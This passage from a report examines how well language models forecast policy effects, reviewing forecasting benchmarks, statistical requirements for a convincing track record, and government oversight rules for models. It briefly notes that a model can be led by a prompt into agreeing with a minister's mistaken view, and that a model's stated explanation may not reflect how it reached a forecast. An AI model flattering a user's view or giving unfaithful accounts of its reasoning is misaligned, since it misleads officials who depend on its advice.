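| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The scores run from 0 to 1 and give benefits and harms equal weight. Always choosing the more common answer scores 0.39. All three models are years old, so the joint prompt's advantage may not hold for current models.

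Another experiment in the study shows how easily a prompt can steer simulated actors. They took a particular action in 5.8% of cases when nobody proposed it, 35.5% after another agent argued for it, and 40.5% when the prompt merely listed it as an option. If a ministry asks simulated employers whether they would cut hours under its new rule, many might therefore say yes only because the question mentioned cutting hours.

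The models' training cutoffs don't rule out leakage either. The test policies date from 2024 or later, and only GPT-3.5, with a stated cutoff of September 2021, clearly predates them. But when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 six questions about events from 2023 onwards, four of its answers contained terms specific to the outcome, though some of these may have been lucky guesses.

### Rule changes on Weibo

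*No Note Is an Island* comes closer to testing forecasts of policy effects, because its answers come from measured activity on Weibo's fact-checking scheme. The researchers fitted a regression to data from before each of five rule changes, allowing for a trend and for differences between weekdays. They extended it forward to estimate activity without the change, then compared this estimate with actual activity on days 1–14 and days 29–90 after the change. The five changes, two periods and four measures of activity, such as the number of notes submitted, give 40 questions, each with the answer "increase", "stable" or "decrease".

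Four language models and 12 people familiar with the scheme received the text of each rule change and the earlier data.

| Forecaster | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.7% |
| Human forecasters, on average | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 39.2% |

Answering "increase" every time would have scored 40%. GPT-6 Astra did clearly better and beat the average human forecaster by about seven questions. However, there are eight questions about each rule change, and their answers tend to agree. For the November 2023 change, which let more people take part, seven of the eight answers are "increase". The model's whole lead over the human forecasters could therefore come from understanding one more rule change than they did.

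The answers are also uncertain. The second rule change came six weeks after the first, so most of the period used to measure the first change's "long-term effect" came after the second. The third was an update to the published description of the rules, and the researchers couldn't verify when the rules themselves changed. Yet the answer key records a fall of more than 20% in both submissions and contributors after it, which suggests that something else was reducing activity. The researchers therefore don't claim that the rule changes caused the differences. They also chose the 20% threshold for "stable" after seeing how many questions would fall into each category. All five changes date from 2023 to 2025, so leakage is possible, though the training text probably contains little about a niche feature of a Chinese platform.

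The researchers also used the models to help set up a simulation of daily activity. Its forecasts had correlations of only −0.10 to 0.16 with the actual daily figures, so a platform could not have used them to decide how many reviewers it needed on a given day.

### AI against expert forecasters

AI systems now forecast general events about as well as the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions about events that haven't happened yet. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these came from the company Cassi AI.

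Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. The institute acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. A more important objection for policy is that about half of ForecastBench's design relies on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had demonstrably beaten that price. A ministry drafting a new benefit rule usually has no market price to start from.

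Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid both problems, because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same period and the AI systems can't see the experts' forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best AI systems scored 20.03 points per question below a team of ten professional forecasters. Metaculus put the gap at 1.25 points over 99 questions in spring 2026 and 0.26 by summer, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual AI system in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest that August.

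Typical questions in the spring tournament were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. Forecasters can do well on these by following the news and expecting most things to stay the same. Metaculus reminded its own AI systems that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. That is sensible for predicting next year's unemployment rate, but the ministry wants to know how much its rule would change that rate. Similarly, CBO forecast levels of health insurance well but the effect of the mandate badly.

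### Conditional questions

To forecast its rule's effect, the ministry needs to predict next year's unemployment both if the government adopts the rule and if it doesn't.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, forecasters Alexander consulted at the institute thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but they expected gradual improvement. The institute is working on a new benchmark to measure the gap.

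Even perfect answers to conditional questions can be misleading, because governments adopt policies for reasons linked to the outcome. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a recession next year. The government has an 80% chance of adopting the benefit rule if a recession is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. The rule lowers unemployment by 0.3 percentage points either way.

| | Unemployment in a recession | Unemployment with no recession | Chance of recession, given the decision | Correct conditional forecast |
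|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government adopts the rule | 6.7% | 4.7% | 80% | 6.3% |
| Government doesn't adopt it | 7.0% | 5.0% | 20% | 5.4% |

Both forecasts in the last column are right. The difference between them is +0.9 points, which reflects the fact that adoption of the rule is a sign of recession. A minister who mistook this difference for the effect of the policy would conclude that the rule destroys jobs.

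The remedy is to compare policies under the same circumstances. Within either unemployment column, the difference is −0.3. Alexander suggests asking AI systems for forecasts under many combinations of circumstances, changing only the policy within each combination. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human panel but cost little with AI. At least one company already does something similar, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

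This comparison can fail if the government acts on private information that isn't in the list of circumstances, because the two groups of forecasts then still differ in more than the policy. It can also fail if the list includes something that the policy itself changes. For example, if the rule works by encouraging firms to advertise more part-time jobs, holding the number of advertised jobs constant would remove much of the rule's effect from the forecast.

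A randomised trial avoids these problems because chance decides where the policy applies, so adoption is not evidence about the state of the economy. The difference between correct forecasts with and without the policy equals the policy's effect, and researchers can compare the forecast difference with the effect measured in the trial. Forecasts recorded before a trial are much better evidence than forecasts recorded before an ordinary policy decision. A simulated world, such as the one in *ForecastBench-Sim*, has the same advantage, but only for events in a game.

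### How many policies a convincing record needs

Suppose an AI system forecasts whether each of a series of policies will raise or lower some outcome, and gets 60% of the directions right. Guessing by coin toss would get 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$ correct answers over $n$ policies. With 40 policies, the system would get 24 right and guessing would get about 20, give or take 3, so the record would be weak evidence that the system forecasts better than chance.

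By the usual convention, a test should have only a 5% chance of mistaking a coin for something else, and an 80% chance of detecting real skill. If the system's true accuracy is $p$, the number of policies needed is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| True accuracy | Independent policies needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 47 |
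| 80% | about 20 |

The policies have to be independent, so the questions can't all be counted separately. If being right on one Weibo question has a correlation of 0.5 with being right on any other about the same rule change, the 40 questions are worth about nine independent ones. Policies adopted in the same year are also connected, because one recession can affect them all. Paleka and colleagues warn that a forecaster can exploit such connections by answering every question as if one big event will happen. If that event has a 50% chance of happening, the forecaster will get an outstanding record half the time.

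The figure of 190 is also optimistic because it assumes that researchers know the true direction of each policy's effect. If they get it wrong one time in ten, a system that is right 60% of the time will appear to be right 58% of the time, and the number needed rises to about 300. A coin flip may also be too weak a baseline. If 60% of policies work as intended, a forecaster who always predicts success will match the AI system without knowing anything about the policies, much as the jurisdiction rule beat the model that read the bills.

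The ministry would also want to know whether the AI system forecasts better than the ministry's analysts. Suppose the system is right on 65% of policies and the analysts on 60%, and that exactly one of them is right on 30% of policies. Detecting that difference would take about 940 policies. Forecasting the size of effects can reduce the number of policies needed, because a near miss and a wild guess then get different scores, but it requires more precise measurements of the true effects.

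An AI system could produce a thousand forecasts in a day, but one ministry would need decades to measure the effects of a thousand policies, or even 190. Governments would have to pool their trials and evaluations to check that many forecasts in a reasonable time.

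## How governments use AI policy advice and how it could be overseen

Governments are already using AI in policy work, although nobody has a long record of scored policy forecasts. Officials in Singapore and Britain have tried using it to look for weaknesses in a draft announcement and to find research, both of which are easier to check than forecasting.

### Testing messages and finding evidence

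Echo is an app from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. An official pastes in a draft announcement, and AI personas (simulated citizens) describe how they might react. According to GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, the team based the personas on transcripts of real focus groups, so the personas' objections trace back to opinions that Singaporeans have expressed.

The team tried Echo on a sample Budget announcement of $2 billion to help employers raise low wages over three years. One persona, a small-business owner, objected to the cost and the regulatory burden. Another, a "critical intellectual", asked what would change once the funding ended. Officials might answer the first objection by explaining the support more clearly, but the second concerns the policy itself.

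GovTech intends officials to treat Echo's output as questions to explore with real focus groups, not as a prediction of public opinion. This is sensible, given how often simulated populations are stereotyped. The modest aim also makes Echo easy to evaluate. An agency could run it before a focus group, then count how many of the group's objections the personas had raised. But an official who reported that seven out of ten personas supported the Budget would be forecasting public opinion, and focus groups are too small and unrepresentative to validate that forecast.

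Policy Atlas, a tool from the British innovation charity Nesta, finds and summarises research and other countries' policies. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots in which forty officials at the health department and ten at the Cabinet Office used the tool on live policy questions. One research officer said it had saved a lot of time on an urgent request about other countries' policies, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. These are users' impressions, and a stronger test would compare the tool's results with a specialist's search and count the important studies the tool missed.

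Finding evidence about a policy is different from forecasting its effects, as a dispute about language in British prisons shows. In April 2022 the Ministry of Justice told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, points to 60 years of research on labelling. Negative labels make other people more likely to expect reoffending, and prisoners who feel stigmatised are more likely to reoffend after release. However, Gilbert found no study showing that the word "resident" measurably reduces reoffending. A tool like Policy Atlas could have found this literature, and an official could have checked each study. But if the official had asked an AI system how many extra offences the directive would cause, the system would have had to produce a number that is in none of the studies.

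People can turn evidence into a forecast without meaning to. Suppose Policy Atlas finds six trials in which home visits reduced hospital admissions by an average of 5%, and someone writes in a briefing that a national programme will do the same. That is a forecast, and it assumes that the country's patients and nurses resemble those in the trials and that the six trials are typical, even though journals prefer to publish trials of treatments that worked. This risk may grow, because the Nesta team also thinks such tools could help the Treasury test what proposed spending would deliver.

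In *AI is changing the policy cycle. Are policymakers ready?*, van de Laar of the United Nations University recommends that governments use AI forecasting and simulation to choose between policies, partly to "help take some of the politics out of policy choice". The example given is a map of transport use, schools and hospitals, which shows present conditions but doesn't predict the effects of changing them. Better forecasts also wouldn't remove the politics, because a forecast can't determine how much weight to give goals such as health. In the AI Economist's pandemic simulation, the recommended spending depended heavily on the weight the researchers gave to health.

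### Is existing policymaking the right comparison?

Gilbert, a former head of data science in Downing Street, begins the case for new tools by arguing that governments often make policy badly without them. He recalls policies that four men from the same school put together overnight, over pizza and beer, for announcement the next morning. An AI forecast would not have to be very good to improve on that process.

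Gilbert's main example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion probation reform that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. The reform transferred low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies on contracts that paid by results. The government couldn't properly measure those results, because reoffending data took two years to arrive and couldn't be attributed to any one company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits, but although the share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million.

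The number of reoffences per offender is the share of offenders who reoffend multiplied by the average number of offences each reoffender commits. After a 22% rise in the second figure, the share would have had to fall by 18% to keep the total constant ($1 - 1/1.22 = 0.18$). It fell only slightly, so reoffences per offender rose. This increase doesn't measure the policy's effect, because some of it might have happened under the old system, and without a pilot there was no group of similar offenders under that system for comparison.

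The ministry's forecast was a poor basis for the decision, but this doesn't show that an AI system would have made a better forecast. Gilbert believes anybody working directly in the field could have explained why the reform would fail, and probation staff did object. If Gilbert is right, the ministry ignored good advice. An AI system might have pointed out that the data would arrive two years late, and officials could have checked that criticism without trusting any forecast. It is much harder to know what figure the system would have given instead of £10.4 billion. Asking a current model would prove little, because its training text probably includes accounts of the failure.

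The worse a government's current forecasts are, the less accurate an AI tool has to be to improve on them, but someone still has to show that it is accurate enough. Suppose that ministers' hurried guesses about a policy's effect on unemployment are typically wrong by 0.4 percentage points, and careful analysts' forecasts by 0.2. An AI system with a typical error of 0.3 would be more accurate than the ministers but less accurate than the analysts. Until the ministry has measured the system's error, it can't know whether using the system would make its forecasts better or worse.

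The quality of AI advice also depends on who asks for it. The four men in Downing Street would presumably write the prompt. In Yanjie He's experiment, including an invented consensus in the prompt reduced a model's accuracy to about the level of guessing. A minister with a confident but mistaken view could easily get an AI system to agree, which would make the policy look better supported.

*Evaluation Task Force flags new guidance on AI tools* (Dunton, 2025) reports that the British government has published guidance on evaluating the impact of AI tools in departments. A department could test whether a tool improves on its existing practice by, for example, giving it to a random half of its policy teams and having experts grade every team's proposals without knowing which teams had used it. This would show whether experts prefer proposals written with the tool, although the tool's forecasts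 could still be wrong.

### How much weight to give an AI forecast

An official who receives an AI forecast will often have one from the ministry's analysts too. If both are right on average and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the AI forecast a weight of

$$w = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_H^2}$$

where $\sigma_A$ is the standard deviation of the AI system's errors and $\sigma_H$ that of the analysts' errors. With the errors of 0.3 and 0.2 points from the example above, the AI forecast should get 31% of the weight. So even the less accurate forecast is worth including, provided that the official knows roughly how inaccurate it is.

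This benefit depends on the analysts working independently. Suppose the two forecasts have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of 0.14 points. If the analysts see the AI forecast first and move their own halfway towards it, that figure rises to 0.16. The two forecasts are also half as far apart, so the official sees closer agreement even though the average is less accurate. The analysts should therefore record their forecast before they see the AI system's.

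Luo and colleagues describe how governments can slowly come to rely too much on a simulation. Once its results are in the official record, later analysts may treat them as facts and calibrate new models to match them, even if everyone at first regarded them as provisional. Luo and colleagues also fear that many legislators lack the technical knowledge to question a simulation and will defer to it instead of using their own judgement. Conventional models carry the same risk. When Congress removed the penalty for being uninsured, few members can have known how much of the projected saving depended on an assumption about people's attitudes to the law.

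### Existing oversight of policy models

Governments and regulators already have rules for checking conventional models, and could extend many of them to language models. Language models are harder to check because the model behind a service can change, a small change in the wording of a question can change the forecast, and the model's stated reasons may not reflect how it produced the forecast.

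The National Academies panel that tested TRIM2 recommended in 1991 that agencies reserve part of every large modelling contract for validation and for repairing the faults it revealed. The contractor would run quick tests in time for the political debate, without holding up the estimates. A separate organisation would later validate the model more thoroughly, including against outside data. The panel saw that this organisation might have a conflict of interest, because it could criticise a model in the hope of selling its own. The panel also wanted agencies to fund research on validation methods and to publish a "quality profile" of each major model, listing the known sources of error and what to investigate next.

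Some of this is cheaper with a language model. Reprogramming how TRIM2 aged its data made the panel's experiment two or three times as expensive as it might have been, whereas rewording a prompt costs almost nothing. The later, independent tests are harder. Providers rarely alter a released version of a model, but they do withdraw versions, and they may reuse a service's name for a newer one. An evaluator working three years after the forecast might therefore be unable to test the model that made it. The ministry could avoid this by using a model that it can download and keep. Otherwise, it would need to store many forecasts for the evaluator to score, and their accuracy would be only indirect evidence about the replacement model.

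Britain's rules followed an expensive mistake. In October 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled the competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line after finding errors in how it had treated inflation and passenger numbers when assessing bids. Nick Macpherson, the senior official at the Treasury, then reviewed the models that departments use and published his findings in March 2013. According to the Ministry of Defence, his review encouraged departments to list their most important models publicly and led to guidance on reliable analysis. The first edition of that guidance was HM Treasury's *The Aqua Book* (2015), and the current edition is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025).

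The guidance defines four roles. A commissioner requests the analysis, an analyst carries it out, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checks were adequate. The assurer must always be independent of the analyst. Analysts should log each important assumption and decision, with the names of those who made and approved it. They should also arrange regular reviews or set a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis. Riskier analyses and new methods need more checking.

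These rules don't prevent every error. The Department for Education made an error in school funding allocations for 2024–25 that its own checks missed, and it commissioned an independent review to find out why. The energy department trains assurers by having them look for faults in a model that colleagues have sabotaged. A similar exercise for AI could include a forecast made with a misleading prompt, to see whether the assurer notices.

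The 2025 edition covers AI as a type of "black box", a model whose workings users can't easily see. It recommends testing such models on data their developers did not use, adding automatic checks for unexpected behaviour, and reporting regularly on the model's "health". This advice suits a system that sorts thousands of applications a week and whose mistakes soon become apparent. Testing a forecast of a single policy in this way would require other policies whose results were not used to develop the model, and these are scarce.

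The guidance also defines validation as checking that analysis meets its users' needs. It recommends regular reviews but does not specifically require departments to compare their forecasts with what happened, so a department could follow it without ever learning whether its forecast was right.

Another of its principles is that analysis should be repeatable, meaning the same inputs should produce the expected results. A language model can meet this principle by answering the same prompt similarly each time, yet give a very different answer when someone rephrases the question. The assurer should therefore write new versions of the prompt without seeing the analyst's, and compare the results.

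An assurer can check a spreadsheet forecast by following its formulas, and may find, for example, that one of them omits inflation. A language model's forecast is harder to check this way because the explanation that comes with it is also generated text, and may leave out whatever actually produced the figure. A partial check is to change something the explanation depends on. If the explanation attributes a fall in unemployment to plentiful vacancies, the assurer can run the forecast again with half as many vacancies. If the forecast stays the same, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. If it changes in the expected direction, vacancies do affect the result, though the explanation may still be incomplete.

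Independent fiscal institutions provide an outside check on ministries. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility examines the government's costings of tax and welfare measures and states whether it endorses them as reasonable. The US Congressional Budget Office produces its own estimates for Congress. In both countries, the politicians who want a measure don't control the official estimate of its cost. But a check on tax and welfare costings would not have covered the economic benefits that the Ministry of Justice expected from its probation reform. The fiscal institution also needs its own evidence. If its staff consult the same language model as the ministry, their estimates may agree because they contain the same error. US welfare models once shared an error in this way, about how many eligible families claimed.

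Bank regulators also have detailed guidance on models. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced rules from 2011. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get it changed. It says banks should compare a model's forecasts with outcomes both before and after they start using it, and should test models bought from other companies even if the seller keeps the code or data secret. It also says banks should look for assumptions that several models share, since one mistake could then affect them all.

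A government could usefully adopt most of this, but the guidance isn't enforceable, and it excludes generative AI, including language models, because the technology is new and changing fast. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another US bank regulator, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI.

The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a framework for generative AI in which controls become stricter as the possible consequences of failure increase. A simple program that can move money may therefore present more risk than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents. In a ministry, though, a minister may rely on an internal document when changing a benefit for millions of people. An AI policy adviser would therefore need strict controls under this approach even if it could only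 write.

Banks can also check their forecasts against outcomes more easily than ministries can. A bank that expects 2% of its borrowers to default will eventually know how many did, but a ministry that forecasts a policy's effect has to plan a way to estimate what would have happened without the policy.

### Whether AI laws cover policy forecasts

Rules specific to AI mostly concern decisions about individuals, so they cover policy forecasts less well than the general rules on government analysis do.

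The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, that can influence its surroundings. In *The Transparency Imperative*, Belfrage, Lorig and colleagues (2025) say it is unclear whether this definition covers the agent-based models that governments use. These models produce predictions, but an analyst normally supervises the simulation and interprets the results, so they may not be autonomous enough. The researchers expect courts to decide, and advise modellers to assume that the Act applies. A language model that infers a forecast from a prompt fits the definition more clearly.

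The Act imposes few duties on AI systems in general. Its more demanding requirements, including those on documentation and human oversight, apply to a list of high-risk uses. The list includes assessing whether a person qualifies for public benefits, but not forecasting how a change in benefit rules would affect unemployment. A system that makes such forecasts therefore appears not to be high-risk, even if its forecast leads a government to cut the benefit for everyone.

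In the United States, the main instrument for overseeing government use of AI is a 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget to federal agencies. For "high-impact" AI, agencies must test the system in realistic conditions before using it, assess its likely costs and benefits, have an independent reviewer inside the agency look for gaps in that assessment, and monitor the system once it is in use (Ho, Martin and Tagal, *The Law of Evaluation*, 2026).

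The memo treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A forecast might qualify if it determined whether a safety regulation went ahead, but one of several estimates in a briefing probably would not. The memo doesn't apply to CBO, which is part of the legislative branch.

Federal agencies must ensure that their contracts allow them to test the AI tools they use in high-stakes settings. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law school that almost signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of the AI system it was buying. A ministry should look for such a clause first, because the clause would prevent most of the checks discussed here.

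The UK Government's AI Playbook sets out ten principles for departments and has sections on quality assurance and managing risk. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the Central Digital and Data Office, describes a testing framework that runs from design to monitoring, in which teams choose tests according to the type of system, its use and its risks. The AQuA Book applies most directly to policy forecasts because it covers all government analysis, whether a spreadsheet or a language model produces it. Where a department uses a black-box model, the approver has to confirm that the team has dealt with the risks and ethical questions, with the Playbook's principles as a guide. All three documents are guidance rather than legislation.

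### Three preconditions for simulating people

Luo and colleagues want stricter conditions for simulations in which language models play members of the public. They worry about accurate simulations as well as bad ones. An accurate simulation of how immigrants respond to government policy could help a ministry improve housing or health services, but another government could use it to find the most effective way to drive immigrants out. Better validation would make both uses more effective.

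Their first precondition is that governments not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Historical data may reflect past discrimination. If officials wrongly turned away disabled applicants for years, for example, a model fitted to the records might predict that disabled people rarely need the benefit. Luo and colleagues would allow such a simulation a significant role only if its developers had checked it against the group's own experience and collected calibration data with its participation. The developers would also have to state which differences within the group the model can't represent. Otherwise, the government should limit the simulation to other people and say so prominently.

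That last option may not work for a benefit reform. The people the simulation leaves out could be the ones most affected, and the ministry would still have to estimate their response. An older model that treats them like everyone else might give a worse estimate.

The second precondition is participation. The people simulated should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, take part in testing it, and be able to dispute the interpretation of its results. The third is accountability. Every important choice should be traceable to an identified person or organisation, whoever commissions the simulation should not control its validation, and the people affected should have a formal way to challenge it. The National Academies and the British government already recommend something close to this, apart from the right of challenge.

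Participation is the most difficult to put into practice, partly because it is slow. GovTech reports that organising focus groups and using their findings can take months, but a minister may have to decide within weeks. Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt these simulations slowly, which would leave time to agree on general standards but wouldn't help with an urgent decision. A ministry could instead consult people about the simulator itself. For example, a standing panel of benefit claimants could examine its assumptions once a year, and the ministry could then use the simulator for several reforms.

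That would also reduce the cost of consultation. The amount of consultation should depend on how the AI is used. Using it to find objections to a draft letter requires much less consultation than using it to set the budget for a national programme.

The need for secrecy makes simulations of some policies harder to oversee. If a government consults the public about a simulated tax rise, people may move their income before the rise takes effect. The AQuA Book lets departments leave a model off their public lists if it concerns a policy still in development, or if knowing about it might change people's behaviour. These are reasonable grounds for delaying publication, but not for keeping the simulation secret after the government has announced the policy. A panel can also examine a simulator without knowing which reform the ministry is considering.

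It is also hard to decide who should represent the people simulated. A panel of claimants will probably attract those with the time and confidence to attend. Paying a random sample to take part would help. But the rule on part-time work might also cause other workers to lose their jobs, who aren't claimants yet and don't know the reform could affect them.

Luo and colleagues also go too far when they treat any disagreement between a simulation and a community's own reports as a failure of the model. People can explain their circumstances better than outsiders can, but they may predict their own behaviour badly. For example, few Medicaid enrollees would predict that they will lose their insurance over missed paperwork, but CBO expects that many will. A disagreement is a good reason to investigate, and reliable records of what people did should carry more weight than either the model or the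 reports.

### A record of one forecast

Luo and colleagues ask developers to publish a continually updated report on each simulation, explaining who built it, how they validated it, and where it has succeeded and failed. A ministry also needs a record of each forecast it uses. Suppose it asks an AI system about its rule on part-time work, which the government is thinking of introducing a year early in a randomly chosen half of the country's regions. Before the government decides, the ministry might record the following:

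| Entry | What the ministry records |
|---|---|
| Question | One year after the rule starts, how will unemployment differ between regions with and without it? |
| Model | Exact version, settings, date, documents supplied, and whether it could search the web |
| Prompts | Five wordings, ten answers to each, all 50 answers stored |
| Baseline | 5.0% in an ordinary year, 6.0% in a recession |
| AI forecast | −0.2 points in an ordinary year, −0.1 in a recession |
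| 90% range | −0.4 to 0 in an ordinary year, −0.3 to +0.1 in a recession |
| Rival forecasts | Analysts: −0.3 in an ordinary year, −0.2 in a recession. Simple rule: no effect |
| Responsible official | Name, how the forecast influenced the advice, and who checked it |
| Review date | Three months after the first year's data arrive |
| Result | Blank until the review |

The ministry should decide in advance how to combine the answers, for instance by averaging the answers to each wording and taking the median of the five averages. Otherwise, an official can try different wordings until one gives the desired result. If the averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 points around −0.2, the most favourable of the five will be about −0.32 on average. Storing only that result would make the policy look about 60% more effective than in the model's typical forecast.

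A credible 90% range has to come from the errors in earlier forecasts, not from the spread of the 50 answers. Answers that all fall between −0.1 and −0.3 show that the model is consistent, but the true effect could be outside that interval, just as some actual changes were outside the range of all 16 TRIM2 forecasts.

Before updating the forecast during the year, the ministry should repeat a fixed set of old questions. A shift in the answers larger than their usual variation suggests that the service has changed. In that case, the ministry should record the new forecast as coming from a different system, even if the product's name is the same.

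A named official is necessary because, as van de Laar points out, an AI system can't be held accountable. The official can be responsible for following the agreed method, telling the minister about the rival forecasts, and making sure the review happens even if the government has lost interest by then, but can't guarantee that the forecast will be right.

Suppose the government goes ahead and a recession follows. A year later, unemployment is 5.9% in the regions without the rule and 5.8% in those with it. The estimated effect is −0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.1. The AI system's forecast for a recession matched this estimate exactly, while the analysts and the no-effect rule were each off by 0.1 points. But the range within two standard errors of the estimate, −0.3 to +0.1, includes all three forecasts, so the ministry has no good reason to prefer the AI system on this evidence.

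The record still prevented a serious misunderstanding. If the ministry had kept only the ordinary-year forecast, it would have expected 4.8% unemployment in the regions with the rule. The actual 5.8% would have looked like a large failure, even though the rule may have helped slightly and the recession caused almost all of the one-point difference.

The ministry can keep the record secret until it announces the policy and still prove that nobody has changed the record since it was made. It could deposit a copy with the national auditor or publish a digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the file. If anyone edited the file, the code would no longer match.

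Records of AI forecasts should also include those for policies that the government rejected. Governments tend to adopt the policies with the most favourable forecasts, and some of those forecasts are favourable only because of an error. An evaluator who checks only adopted policies will therefore overestimate how over-optimistic the system's forecasts are in general. The full records show how many policies the government chose from, which helps the evaluator allow for the effect of this selection.
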